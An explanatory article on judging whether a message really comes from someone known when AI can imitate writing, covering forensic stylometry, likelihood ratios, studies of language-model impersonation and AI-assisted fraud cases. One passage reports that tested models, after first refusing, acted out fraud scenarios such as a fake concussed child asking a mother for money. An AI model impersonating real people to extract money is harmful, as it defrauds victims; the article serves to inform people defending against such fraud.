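# How to tell that a message really comes from someone you know when AI can imitate their writing

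## How does a reader judge that a message comes from someone they know?

People usually decide without thinking that a message comes from someone they know, because the name is familiar and the message sounds like that person. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now imitate a particular person's writing, so how a message sounds is less reliable evidence of who wrote it than it used to be.

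A woman gets a text from a number she does not have saved. The writer claims to be her sister, with a new phone and number, and asks to borrow £400 until Friday because the rent is due. The text opens with the family nickname and ends with two kisses and no full stop, as her sister's texts do. The woman has to decide whether to send the money.

### What there is to trust

Several things about a message can be genuine or false, and people often don't distinguish between them. The identifier is the phone number, address or username that the message appears to come from. It belongs to an account with a phone company or messaging service, and whoever controls the account can send from the identifier. In an encrypted app, the account also has an encryption key. The person sending the message may not be the account's owner, and may not be the author of the words, which a secretary or chatbot could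 have drafted.

Style is evidence of who composed the words. When the woman recognizes her sister's style, she infers that her sister composed the message and therefore that her sister is the one typing. In ordinary life both inferences hold, so she has no reason to consider them separately.

Style is convenient to check because the reader doesn't have to compare a code or make a call. Readers mostly don't notice that they are checking it until a message departs from how the person usually writes. Lazbin, in *The Impact of Message Length and Medium on Imitation Attack Creation*, gives the examples of a ten-year-old sister who calls mountain scenery "placid" and a friend who usually writes long run-on sentences but suddenly writes short, abrupt ones. A reader would have to know the person to notice either.

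Research on phishing (fraudulent messages that pose as legitimate ones) suggests the same, although phishing emails often pose as coming from a company rather than a relative. In *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) studied 21 IT experts and found that they suspect phishing only when they notice some feature of an email, usually a link that prompts an action. They then look for technical details to settle the question. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, a survey of 297 people across the United States by Wash, Nthala and Rader, found that ordinary users do much the same. They also have knowledge that IT experts and filters lack, which presumably includes how a sister spells.

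Almost everyone in the interviews behind Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021) had spotted several problems in a fake email. But real emails are often odd too, and people are used to putting up with them, so noticing problems didn't always make them suspect phishing. Those who did suspect it mostly contacted the sender or asked somebody else, and they reached the right answer. A good imitation has nothing odd in it, so it gives the reader no reason to start checking.

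### Keys, signatures and second channels

Some of the checks that might replace judging by style use cryptography. A phone running an encrypted messaging app generates a pair of large numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that can be given to anyone. Anyone with the sister's public key can use it to scramble a message so that only her private key will unscramble it. The scheme depends on the private key being impractical to work out from the public one.

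End-to-end encryption is the arrangement in which only the devices at the two ends can unscramble the messages, so that the company carrying them cannot read them. (In practice the apps use the key pairs to agree on further, short-lived keys, which do the actual scrambling. They still depend on having the right public key to begin with.)

A key pair can also produce a digital signature. The sister's phone combines her private key with a message to make a string of data that nobody could make without the private key and that anyone with her public key can check. If one character of the message changes on the way, the check fails. A valid signature therefore ties the message to her key, but it doesn't show who was using the phone or who came up with the wording.

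The app on the woman's phone normally fetches her sister's public key from the company's server, and she never sees it. Someone who controls the server, or the connection to it, could supply their own key instead. Her phone would then scramble her messages for the attacker, who could unscramble them, read or alter them, scramble them again with the sister's real key and pass them on. The attacker would do the same with the sister's messages. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack, and the conversation looks normal on both screens.

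A reader can check a doubtful message through a second channel, which is any other way of reaching the supposed sender. If that person is the reader's sister, the reader could call her old number or her landline, or knock on her door. This requires no cryptography, and it works as long as the impostor doesn't also control the second channel.

### Four situations

Most cases of doubt about a message fall under one of four situations, which differ in what exactly is false.

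| Situation | Identifier | Account | Key | Person at the keyboard | Author of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New or look-alike identifier | Impostor's | Impostor's | Impostor's | Impostor | Impostor or AI |
| (b) Account takeover | Genuine | Genuine, in the wrong hands | Genuine or newly made | Impostor | Impostor or AI |
| (c) Man in the middle | Genuine | Genuine | False | Correspondent, unless the attacker adds text | Correspondent, unless the attacker adds text |
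| (d) AI-written words | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine | Correspondent | AI |

The text about the rent, if it is fraudulent, belongs to (a), as does an email from an address with one letter changed. Style used to be a strong check in these cases, because a stranger who had never read the sister's texts had to guess the nickname and the kisses, and would usually get them wrong.

In (b), everything technical looks right. The message arrives in the usual thread, below years of real messages, so the writing style was often the only thing that could look wrong. But the impostor may be able to scroll up and read how the account's owner writes.

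Writing style was never much help in (c). An attacker who only reads the messages leaves the sister's words unchanged, and one who alters a message may need to change only a bank account number, which looks the same whoever types it.

There is no impostor in (d). Someone who notices that a brother's condolence note is strangely smooth may wrongly conclude that it came from someone else. A sudden change of voice from a familiar account used to suggest that another person was typing, but now it may mean only that the account's owner asked a chatbot for help with a hard letter.

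### Style as evidence before AI

Scholars have used style to identify authors since at least the 1880s, when Thomas Mendenhall began measuring word lengths, as Lazbin recounts. The best-known success is with the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous essays supporting the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written about a dozen of them. In 1964, Mosteller and Wallace attributed the disputed essays by comparing them with others whose author was certain, and their results agreed with what historians already supposed.

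Relatives can do something similar without statistics. In 1995 the FBI was looking for the Unabomber, an unidentified man who sent bombs by post. It pushed for his manifesto to be published because its leaders hoped somebody would recognise the writing, according to HSToday.

Linda Patrik suspected that her husband's brother, Ted Kaczynski, whom she had never met, was the Unabomber. Her husband David was doubtful until he compared Ted's old letters with the Unabomber's manifesto and found the same odd wording in both, including the phrase "cool-headed logician" and an unusual version of the proverb about having one's cake and eating it. Even then, he told the South China Morning Post, he put the chance that it was Ted at no more than 50-50.

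Those were long texts, whereas phone messages are short. Two English murder cases tested whether style could identify who wrote such short messages. In both, the killer had the victim's phone, so they belong to situation (b). Danielle Jones, aged fifteen, disappeared on 18 June 2001. Her uncle, Stuart Campbell, sent himself two texts from her phone to mislead the police, according to Times Higher Education's *How text messages can betray criminals* (2006). One was in capitals, but Danielle usually texted in lower case. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard testified that she was unlikely to have written the messages, and a jury convicted Campbell in December 2002. The case also relied on phone-mast records, which placed both phones within range of the same mast when one of the texts was sent.

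Jenny Nicholl, aged nineteen, disappeared on 30 June 2005. Her killer, David Hodgson, drove to Carlisle and to Jedburgh in Scotland to send texts from her phone, and her mother went to both places to look for her. The messages that Grant reproduces in *Txt 4n6* have Nicholl's clipped spellings and digits in place of words, but also "meself" and "me" where she wrote "myself" and "my". Coulthard found nine features that separated her texting from Hodgson's. He testified that the disputed texts were inconsistent with her style and compatible with Hodgson's. Under questioning, he would say only that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, describe Hodgson and another killer as deliberately copying their victims' style.

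Grant later measured how similar the texts in the Nicholl case were. He marked each feature as present or absent in each message, then compared messages in pairs using Jaccard's coefficient, which is the number of features two messages share divided by the number that appear in either, and ranges from zero to one. Pairs with one Nicholl text and one Hodgson text always scored zero, partly because Coulthard had picked features that distinguished the two writers. Pairs of Nicholl's own texts averaged only 0.23. A single text contains few of its writer's habits, so one message is weak evidence even when the writer is consistent.

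*TXT 4N6*, a later article by Grant with nearly the same title, describes a third case, in which Christopher Birks sent texts from his wife's phone to disguise when and how she had died. The article also lists innocent reasons for a change of style, such as writing to a different recipient or switching between a keypad, a touch screen and dictation. A sister who really has a new phone may therefore text a little oddly.

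Untrained readers are poor at detecting when one person imitates another in a short message. Lazbin showed ten people four messages by one writer and asked whether a fifth was by the same writer or an imitator. They were right 55 per cent of the time. They gave 31 right answers and 19 wrong ones for emails of about 300 characters. For texts of about 90 characters, they gave 27 right answers and 23 wrong ones, which is consistent with guessing. Ten judges is a very small sample, and all were strangers to the writers, so the experiment does not measure how well someone who knows the writer would do.

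### How much a familiar style is worth

The likelihood ratio gives a way to weigh such evidence. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the sender is genuine than if the sender is an impostor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the rule for using it:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. Most specialists in forensic inference favour this framework, according to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025). In a case of Grant's, one writer always spelled "just" in full, while another did so about a third of the time and otherwise wrote "jst". Seeing "just" therefore favours the first writer by a likelihood ratio of about three to one.

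Now suppose, with invented figures, that one in five texts like the one about the rent is genuine. The prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose too that the real sister would sound like herself 90 per cent of the time and a stranger would manage it 3 per cent of the time. The ratio is 30, and the posterior odds are 7.5 to 1, or a probability of about 88 per cent. Give the stranger a language model and some of her old messages, and let the imitation succeed 60 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability to about 27 per cent, for exactly the same text. (Most of the six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested still had trouble matching individual writers, by a software measure of style.)

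In situation (d), the evidence weakens because the sister's own messages sound less like her. If she has a chatbot write so many of her texts that she sounds like herself only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 and her style doesn't help the reader judge whether a message is from her.

The prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If the text had come from the sister's usual account, the woman might reasonably have started with odds of a thousand to one that it was genuine, and an odd style that counted ten to one against it would still have left the odds at a hundred to one. This is why account takeover is hard to detect from writing style. In Grant's survey of 186 phones seized by an English police force, only twelve had case files recording a suspicion that someone other than the owner had sent messages, which gives some idea of how seldom the question comes up.

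Nobody texting a relative knows the true probabilities, and it is easy to overcount the evidence. In a 1964 Los Angeles robbery case, a prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the probabilities of a couple's features, including a beard and a moustache, to get odds of 1 in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because such features tend to go together. The nickname, the two kisses and the missing full stop can go together too, since an impostor can copy all of them from one old conversation. The woman should not count them as separate reasons to pay.

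## How well can a model imitate one person's writing, and who notices?

We assumed that a language model with some of the sister's old messages would sound like her 60 per cent of the time. That figure was invented, and it lowered the chance that her text was genuine from 88 to 27 per cent. Researchers have measured how often such imitations pass as genuine, using readers who know the person and software that compares writing styles. The results range from almost never to nearly always, depending on the model, the kind of text and the judge.

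### Three minutes with a friend or a machine

For *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton collected messages from 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew at least one of them. The participants chatted by text for three minutes at a time, sometimes with the person they knew and sometimes with a language model imitating that person. After each chat, they said which it had been and rated their confidence from one to seven. Some of the set topics required personal knowledge, such as the best holiday the person had been on, but others didn't, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The team delayed the models' replies to match each person's typing speed.

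The team used either prompting or fine-tuning to make each model imitate a person. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and gives it a sample of the person's messages along with its instructions. The team prompted three leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's messages. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Most versions also had a "memory", a set of notes about the person's life drawn from old messages.

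Participants accepted the real person as genuine in 70.53 per cent of chats. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with memory passed in 44.44 per cent, Claude, the best of the prompted models, in 25 per cent, and GPT-4o in 5.41 per cent. General ability did not determine how well a model imitated someone, since Llama is the weakest of the four models at most other tasks. Fine-tuning it cost less than $5 in computing, and with only 500 examples of a person's replies it did about as well as Claude.

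It is less clear that the memory helped. Without it, the same fine-tuned model passed in 42.11 per cent of chats, and both rates have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Participants found the model with memory more convincing on personal topics, but it sometimes brought up remembered facts where they weren't relevant.

The prompted models failed mostly because their messages sounded too polished and too eager. Claude picked up abbreviations and emoji, but a participant who caught it complained of "way too much enthusiasm". The fine-tuned models got the tone right more often, but abrupt changes of subject revealed them. Participants didn't always detect the imitation even when it got a fact wrong. One didn't remember the friend being into photography but still judged the chat genuine, rating it six out of seven.

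Only two facts about the participants predicted whether they would detect the AI's imitation, how often the two people texted and their experience with AI. Friends and siblings who seldom texted each other struggled, however close they were. This makes sense, because people learn someone's texting style from texts. A woman who mostly talks to her sister on the phone may know her very well but have few texts to compare a new message with.

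Some participants asked about current events, such as that year's Super Bowl halftime show, or about conditions where the other person was. They consistently identified the machine, because the models had no live information. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work. Questions about current events are probably less useful now, since many assistants can search the web and a human impostor can look up a halftime show. A question about the weather outside the sister's window is harder to answer, provided the impostor doesn't know where she is.

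The team also tested the models on fraud scenarios. Many refused a direct request, but all of them eventually acted out scenarios such as inventing an emergency to get money. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter with a concussion after a car accident and asked a mother for help with more than $2,000 of medical bills.

### What a reader's verdict is worth

These pass rates can replace the invented figures in the sister's case. Suppose the woman's feeling that the text sounds right is as reliable as the participants' verdicts. A reader judges a genuine chat to be genuine with probability 0.705, and judges the best imitation to be genuine with probability 0.444. The likelihood ratio is therefore

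0.705 / 0.444 ≈ 1.6

Against GPT-4o, the ratio is 0.705 / 0.054, or about 13. The table's last column applies each ratio to the same prior odds as before, 1 to 4.

| Imitator in the experiment | Chats judged genuine | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the sister's text is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 13.0 | 77% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 5.6 | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 2.8 | 41% |
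| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% | 2.8 | 41% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Llama, full message history, no memory | 42.1% | 1.7 | 30% |
| Llama, full message history, with memory | 44.4% | 1.6 | 28% |

The chance would be 20 per cent with no evidence, so against the best imitator the familiar style changes it by only eight percentage points. The figure of 1.6 is rough because the team tested that model in 108 chats. Given the sampling error in its pass rate alone, the true ratio could be between about 1.3 and 2.

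A verdict of "this is a machine" is also weak evidence. Participants gave it in 29 per cent of chats with the real person and 56 per cent of chats with the best imitator, so it was less than twice as likely with the imitator. Even with GPT-4o, it was only about three times as likely as with the real person, because participants so often mistook their real friends for machines.

The study's design partly explains that last result. The participants knew that some of their partners were machines, which made them more likely to suspect one, and the real person was typing in only 285 of the 1,018 reported chats. A woman reading a text from her sister expects her sister, so she would accept more real messages and more imitations, and the ratio would probably be even closer to one. The participants were also mostly computer science students in their early twenties who had used AI before, and Shi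 and colleagues suspect that other people would do worse.

Other features of the experiment suggest the opposite. The fine-tuned models had learned from years of real messages that the imitated people willingly provided. A stranger texting from a new number, as in situation (a), usually has no such messages, but somebody who has taken over the sister's account may have all of hers. The participants could also ask questions for three minutes, whereas a reader who acts on a text without replying has only the text.

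### Friends notice more than strangers

Lazbin's judges, who did little better than guessing, had never met the writers whose messages they read. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference knowing the writer makes. A volunteer gave the researchers more than ten years of private messages, which they used to build five imitators, all using the same small model. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years then ranked six replies to each question, including the volunteer's own. Five strangers who had seen only a short profile did the same.

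The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation, but the strangers preferred one of the imitators to the volunteer by a wide margin. For example, when asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer picked big cities and gave a short reason. One imitator called it "a tough one", said that both had their appeal and asked the question back. A stranger can't know whether the volunteer is that diplomatic.

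Fine-tuning helped more with the tone of everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped more with the volunteer's opinions. Imitators that used both methods came closest, though friends still preferred the volunteer's own writing.

*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller test with strangers. Fifteen postgraduate students compared a model's reply in a Twitter conversation with the person's real reply. Seven thought the real reply sounded more like the person, five chose the model's and three said both did. When the model had seen only a paraphrase with the informal style removed, fourteen chose the real reply and nobody chose the model's. Studies that test strangers therefore tend to understate what someone close to the writer, such as a sister, could notice.

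People might not notice much in a short exchange, even when someone is imitating a friend. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two partners at once, a friend and somebody pretending to be that friend, and pick the real one. In the first round, the impostors were human too. Thirty people, mostly students, played in ten groups of three who knew each other well. They picked correctly in 17 of 30 games, where guessing would average 15. Those who picked wrongly were, on average, 72 per cent confident.

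The game was hard because messages averaged seven words and the rules forbade the personal questions that a suspicious friend would ask first. The impostor was also a friend of the target, and closeness helps both the impostor write a convincing fake and the reader spot it. This may explain why, among the closest groups, one got every game wrong while two others got every game right.

The team then built an imitator of the lead author, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part, and they chose him over the machine in 13 of 20 games. In ten other games, the machine competed with a friend pretending to be him, and the machine won seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Thirteen out of twenty is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the study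 doesn't show whether his friends could tell him from the machine. It does suggest that human impostors who know their target are a demanding standard, and that the machine wasn't obviously worse than they were.

All three teams that tested friends used models released in 2024. Stronger models have come out since, but general strength may not make them better at imitating someone, since GPT-4o and o1 did poorly compared with a small fine-tuned model. The best evidence on newer models comes from software.

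### How software compares two styles

Authorship verification software estimates from style whether the same person wrote two texts. A common method starts by using a model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Developers train the model on texts by known authors so that texts by the same person get similar embeddings and texts by different people get dissimilar ones, ideally regardless of topic.

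If the lists for two texts are *a* and *b*, one can picture each as an arrow and measure the angle between them. Cosine distance is

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. The distance is zero when the arrows point the same way and grows as they diverge. The last step is to choose a threshold. Below it, the software counts the two texts as having one author.

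Gupta and Ishihara set their threshold using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. Pairs by the same reviewer were 0.20 apart on average, pairs by different reviewers were 0.37 apart, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648. The groups overlap, so the software makes mistakes even when people wrote all the reviews. A random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair about 96 per cent of the time.

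They then picked the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently and gave six models available in January 2026 three reviews by each reviewer. Each model had to write a new review in that person's style, about a different kind of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews in total, because the test used two sets of examples and two versions of the instructions for each reviewer.

| Model | Reviews that passed as the reviewer's own |
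|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini imitated the reviewers largely by copying them. Under each version of the instructions, including one that told it not to copy, its reviews contained around 700 sentences that exactly matched the examples. Two batches of reviews by the same human writers had 58 such matches between them. Elsewhere, Gemini changed only the subject, turning a reviewer's complaint about convincing "fitbit" to do something into one about convincing "the developers".

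Gupta and Ishihara don't regard reusing a person's sentences as real imitation of style, and for a linguist it isn't. A person deciding whether to send money may not care about the difference, because a text that reuses her sister's own sentences will sound like her sister. Reuse could also backfire if the woman remembers reading the same sentence last month, which no style software would check.

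The experiment also found that five of the six models imitated a person more closely when that person's reviews were more alike. How unusual the person's style was made no reliable difference. So the results give no reason to think that private spellings make someone hard to copy if the spellings are always the same. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent of more than 2,000, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for people in general.

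### Why the software studies disagree

GPT-4o's success at imitating a person varies greatly with the test. Shi and colleagues' participants detected it in about 19 out of 20 chats. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, found that verification software accepted 96 per cent of the emails GPT-4o wrote in other people's styles. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, also tested GPT-4o's imitations of emails and found that software rejected most of them.

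Wang and colleagues tested six models on 400 authors. They gave each model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, and asked it to write that text. The software then compared the result with the original. It accepted 95 to 97 per cent of the imitated emails and news articles as the same author's work, 50 to 66 per cent of the posts from the forum site Reddit, and 17 to 21 per cent of the blog posts.

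As a control, four of the models also wrote the same texts from the summary alone, without seeing any of the author's writing. The software still accepted about 85 per cent of their emails and 93 or 94 per cent of their news articles. A model can't imitate a style it has never seen, so most of that acceptance presumably came from the shared subject matter and the conventions of the genre. Seeing the author's writing raised acceptance by about 11 percentage points for emails and at most four for news. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, classed 83 per cent of GPT-4o's imitated emails as machine-written.

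Zeng and Nini's design leaves less room for this. For each kind of text (emails, text messages and tweets), the model always rewrote the same source text, written by someone other than the target, so the subject matter gave no clue to who was being imitated. Zeng and Nini used six verification methods, three of which also hid nouns, verbs and other words that carry the topic. They turned each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the same author and negative when it favours different authors.

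Nearly all the scores were negative. One method, AdHominem, mostly gave scores near zero, which were inconclusive. Giving the model elaborate instructions worked no better than giving it a single sentence. The rejections were weakest for emails, where a routine subject such as a meeting leaves little room for personal style, and strongest for tweets. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that formal writing is easier to imitate than informal writing.

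The studies also disagree partly because some put more effort into the imitation than others. Wang and colleagues, Zeng and Nini, and Gupta and Ishihara all relied on prompting, because they wanted to know what an ordinary person with a chatbot could do. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) built systems tailored to each target author, one of which used fine-tuning. They rewrote fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters) so that software would attribute it to the target author. At best, this worked 78 per cent of the time, with models much smaller than GPT-4o.

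That number is a maximum. In the first round, the fine-tuned system succeeded 77 per cent of the time with one author and 11 per cent with another. The team also attacked only one verification model, and others may not have the same weakness. High success rates against style software are not new. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, untrained volunteers imitated another writer themselves, without language models. They spent little time on it and still fooled some of the software up to 67 per cent of the time.

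The studies' findings are more compatible than they look from the headline figures. A chatbot given a few samples usually can't imitate a private person's informal style well enough to fool good software. Fine-tuning a model on the person's own writing can work considerably better, as it did with Shi and colleagues' human participants. A formal text about a known subject may pass as genuine with hardly any imitation.

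### Why a reader and a program can differ

Software can detect signs of imitation that few readers would notice, such as an overly varied vocabulary. Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o used a wider vocabulary and repeated itself less than the people it imitated. One of the six methods looks for short runs of characters that recur across a person's texts, and the imitations contained too few of them.

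A human impostor can fail in the same way. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise and, as Zeng and Nini recount, emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later found that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did. The emails had fooled some of their recipients, even though this difference was visible in the text.

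Readers judge more than style. Wellyanto and colleagues' players mentioned punctuation and word choice, but also humour, sympathy and what the person knew about football or biology. Software that looks only at style can't tell whether the sister's rent is due on Friday, or whether she would ask for money at all. So it may catch an imitation that would fool a relative, or miss one that a relative would reject because a fact is wrong. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a text may need to be much less accurate to deceive a person than to deceive a program, particularly when the person isn't looking closely.

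Short messages are a separate problem for software. Alperin and colleagues cut the stories in their dataset to about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because earlier research had found that to be the shortest adequate length. That is roughly 190 English words, or about 27 messages at the average of seven words each in Wellyanto and colleagues' games. Zeng and Nini tested text messages, but they joined many together first. A single text shows too few of its writer's habits, as in the Nicholl case.

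The same limit applies to email security products that compare a message with the supposed sender's past writing. A long email from a company's finance director may contain enough writing to compare, but there is little in one that reads "Are you at your desk?"

### When the real sender uses AI

Zeng and Nini suspect that two of their methods rejected the imitations partly because the text read like machine writing in general, and not only because it differed from the target's style. If so, the same methods could reject a genuine email that the sender had asked a chatbot to tidy up. They would have correctly detected the chatbot's wording, but a user could wrongly conclude that someone else sent the email. This is situation (d), and a human reader can make the same mistake.

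There is little good evidence on how often people use AI for messages to friends, family and colleagues, but they seem willing to let it write for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph giving their opinion, edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it, and then chose between the two. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of 4,503 cases. In just over half of those, the writers said they chose it because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. These were statements of opinion written for a study, and people may feel differently about using AI for a birthday message.

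Some people use AI to help them communicate in close relationships. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who had taken AI's suggestions on how to communicate with others. One of them, Kelly, discovered that her mother had consulted AI about how to talk to her, and was moved almost to tears by her mother's effort. Other interviewees disliked the idea, and one called AI-assisted communication "a perfunctory act". Because the study included only people who already used AI this way, it doesn't show how common the practice is.

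*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that participants regarded apologies and messages of blame as less revealing of the sender's moral character if they were labeled as AI-assisted. Ordinary texts carry no such label, so a daughter who gets an unusually smooth apology from her father has to guess whether he had help, he took more care than usual, or someone else has taken over his account.

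The prior odds matter here, as they did for the sister's usual account. If the odds that the apology is genuine start at a thousand to one, a feeling that it reads like a machine wrote it would lower them only to about 530 to one, assuming that feeling is as reliable as Shi and colleagues measured against their best imitator.

Getting better at spotting AI writing would not solve this, because the real sender may use AI too. In an invented example, a colleague uses AI to draft one in ten of their emails, and an impostor, who always uses AI, sends one in a thousand of the emails from the colleague's account. Out of 10,000 emails from that account, a reader who recognizes AI writing perfectly would flag all ten from the impostor and 999 from the colleague. About 99% of the flagged emails would be from the colleague.

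## How do impostors succeed against people who know the person being imitated?

The people in the experiments had little to do except judge who was writing, whereas fraudsters keep their targets busy with tasks such as signing a form, paying a bill or rescuing a relative. They often also give the target a reason not to ask anyone else about it. In the documented cases, fraudsters do more than imitate the person, and writing style is often a small part of the imitation.

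### A chief executive and a lawyer

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They allege that the three men and others took about $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom, and that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges. The case has not yet gone to trial.

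In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa uses the indictment to describe one attempt. On 8 October 2024, an employee of a major New York investment bank received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. It began, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on". The email came through an electronic signature service with a nondisclosure agreement attached, and it told the employee to phone a named outside lawyer to arrange a compliance call later that day.

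*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the group sometimes used platforms such as DocuSign for this step. These services send email for customers from their own addresses, so the employee would not expect to see the chief executive's address. A nondisclosure agreement is also the sort of document that people sign this way.

The group would then try to arrange a phone or video call, where they used AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a large international firm, played by another member of the group. They generally used real lawyers' names, so an employee who searched for the name would probably find a real person at a real firm.

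Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script for these conversations, headed "Lawyer Call". In it, the lawyer explains that the deal must stay secret because the company the employer is supposedly buying is publicly traded, so leaks could lead to insider trading. If the employee asks whether anyone else has signed a nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer replies that the chief executive expected the question and that nobody else has signed yet. After that answer, the employee can't consult a colleague without feeling that they are going behind the boss's back.

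The employee in New York authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it, for reasons the indictment doesn't give. Whoever stopped the payment had presumably not been on the calls, so nobody had spent the day persuading them. The indictment alleges that the group used the same approach the following month to take about $2.68 million from a Rhode Island bank.

The group targeted thousands of companies, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists the six losses that prosecutors itemized, which total about $31.9 million and average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, only about two dozen companies paid, though the number would be higher if prosecutors itemized the largest losses. So the fraud may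 have failed around 99 times in 100 and still been very lucrative.

This case belongs to situation (a), because the impostors wrote and called from their own accounts. The opening line is ordinary office prose that didn't require imitating any of the chief executive's writing habits. Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate voices and faces, but none of these reports mentions AI-written emails.

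The employee spoke to the chief executive and a lawyer before authorizing the payment, but these conversations couldn't verify the request because the impostors had arranged both. A check through a second channel works only if the recipient already had the number or address, or found it without the sender's help.

Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who suspected phishing when he was first contacted in 2024 but was then convinced by a video call. The people on the call looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognized. All of them were fakes, and his employer, the engineering firm Arup, lost about $25.6 million.

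### Criminals who read the mail first

An impostor who has the real account doesn't need to copy anyone's face. In April 2026, a jury in Toledo, Ohio, convicted three people over a fraud that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims in 47 states and 19 countries. Another 22 defendants had pleaded guilty, according to *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+ Victims*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, that doesn't mention AI.

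The criminals broke into people's email accounts and read the correspondence until they understood each victim's business and contacts. Then they emailed a request for payment to the account's owner or to someone corresponding with the owner. The request fitted what the recipient was already doing, so it looked like ordinary business. One company sent $2.7 million to a shell company.

Such a request is situation (b) when it comes from the hacked account. When the criminals write to the account's owner in a supplier's name, they need another address, so that is situation (a), but they have inside knowledge that a stranger would lack. Prosecutors don't say how often each happened.

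Either way, the victims were relying mainly on context. People are unlikely to study the wording of an invoice that names the right job and arrives at about the right time. Asking the sender which job it was for would not have helped, because the impostor could find the answer in the mailbox. To catch this kind of impostor, a reader needs to ask about something never mentioned in that mailbox or contact the sender outside the email account.

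A hacked mailbox also contains everything an impostor would need to fine-tune a model on the owner's writing, as Shi and colleagues did with volunteers' messages.

### Officials and their contacts

The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials or people who knew them. After some friendly conversation, the impostor would suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a link that actually gave the impostor access to the target's account. In a second notice that December, the FBI said such activity dated back to 2023 and that the targets included officials' relatives and personal acquaintances.

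In June 2025, someone opened a Signal account under a display name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, lets users choose any display name, so the name was no evidence of who was writing. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable reported by the Washington Post. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

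These approaches start in situation (a) and aim to reach situation (b). Once the impostors control one official's account, they can use it to write to that person's friends, who have far less reason for doubt than the official had.

Other attackers have got into Signal accounts without pretending to be anyone the victim knew. Signal lets people link a computer or tablet to their account by scanning a QR code with their phone. In February 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that groups aligned with Russia had hidden these codes in pages disguised as group chat invitations. Scanning one linked the attacker's device to the victim's account. From then on, new messages arrived on both devices at once, and the victim's phone kept working normally.

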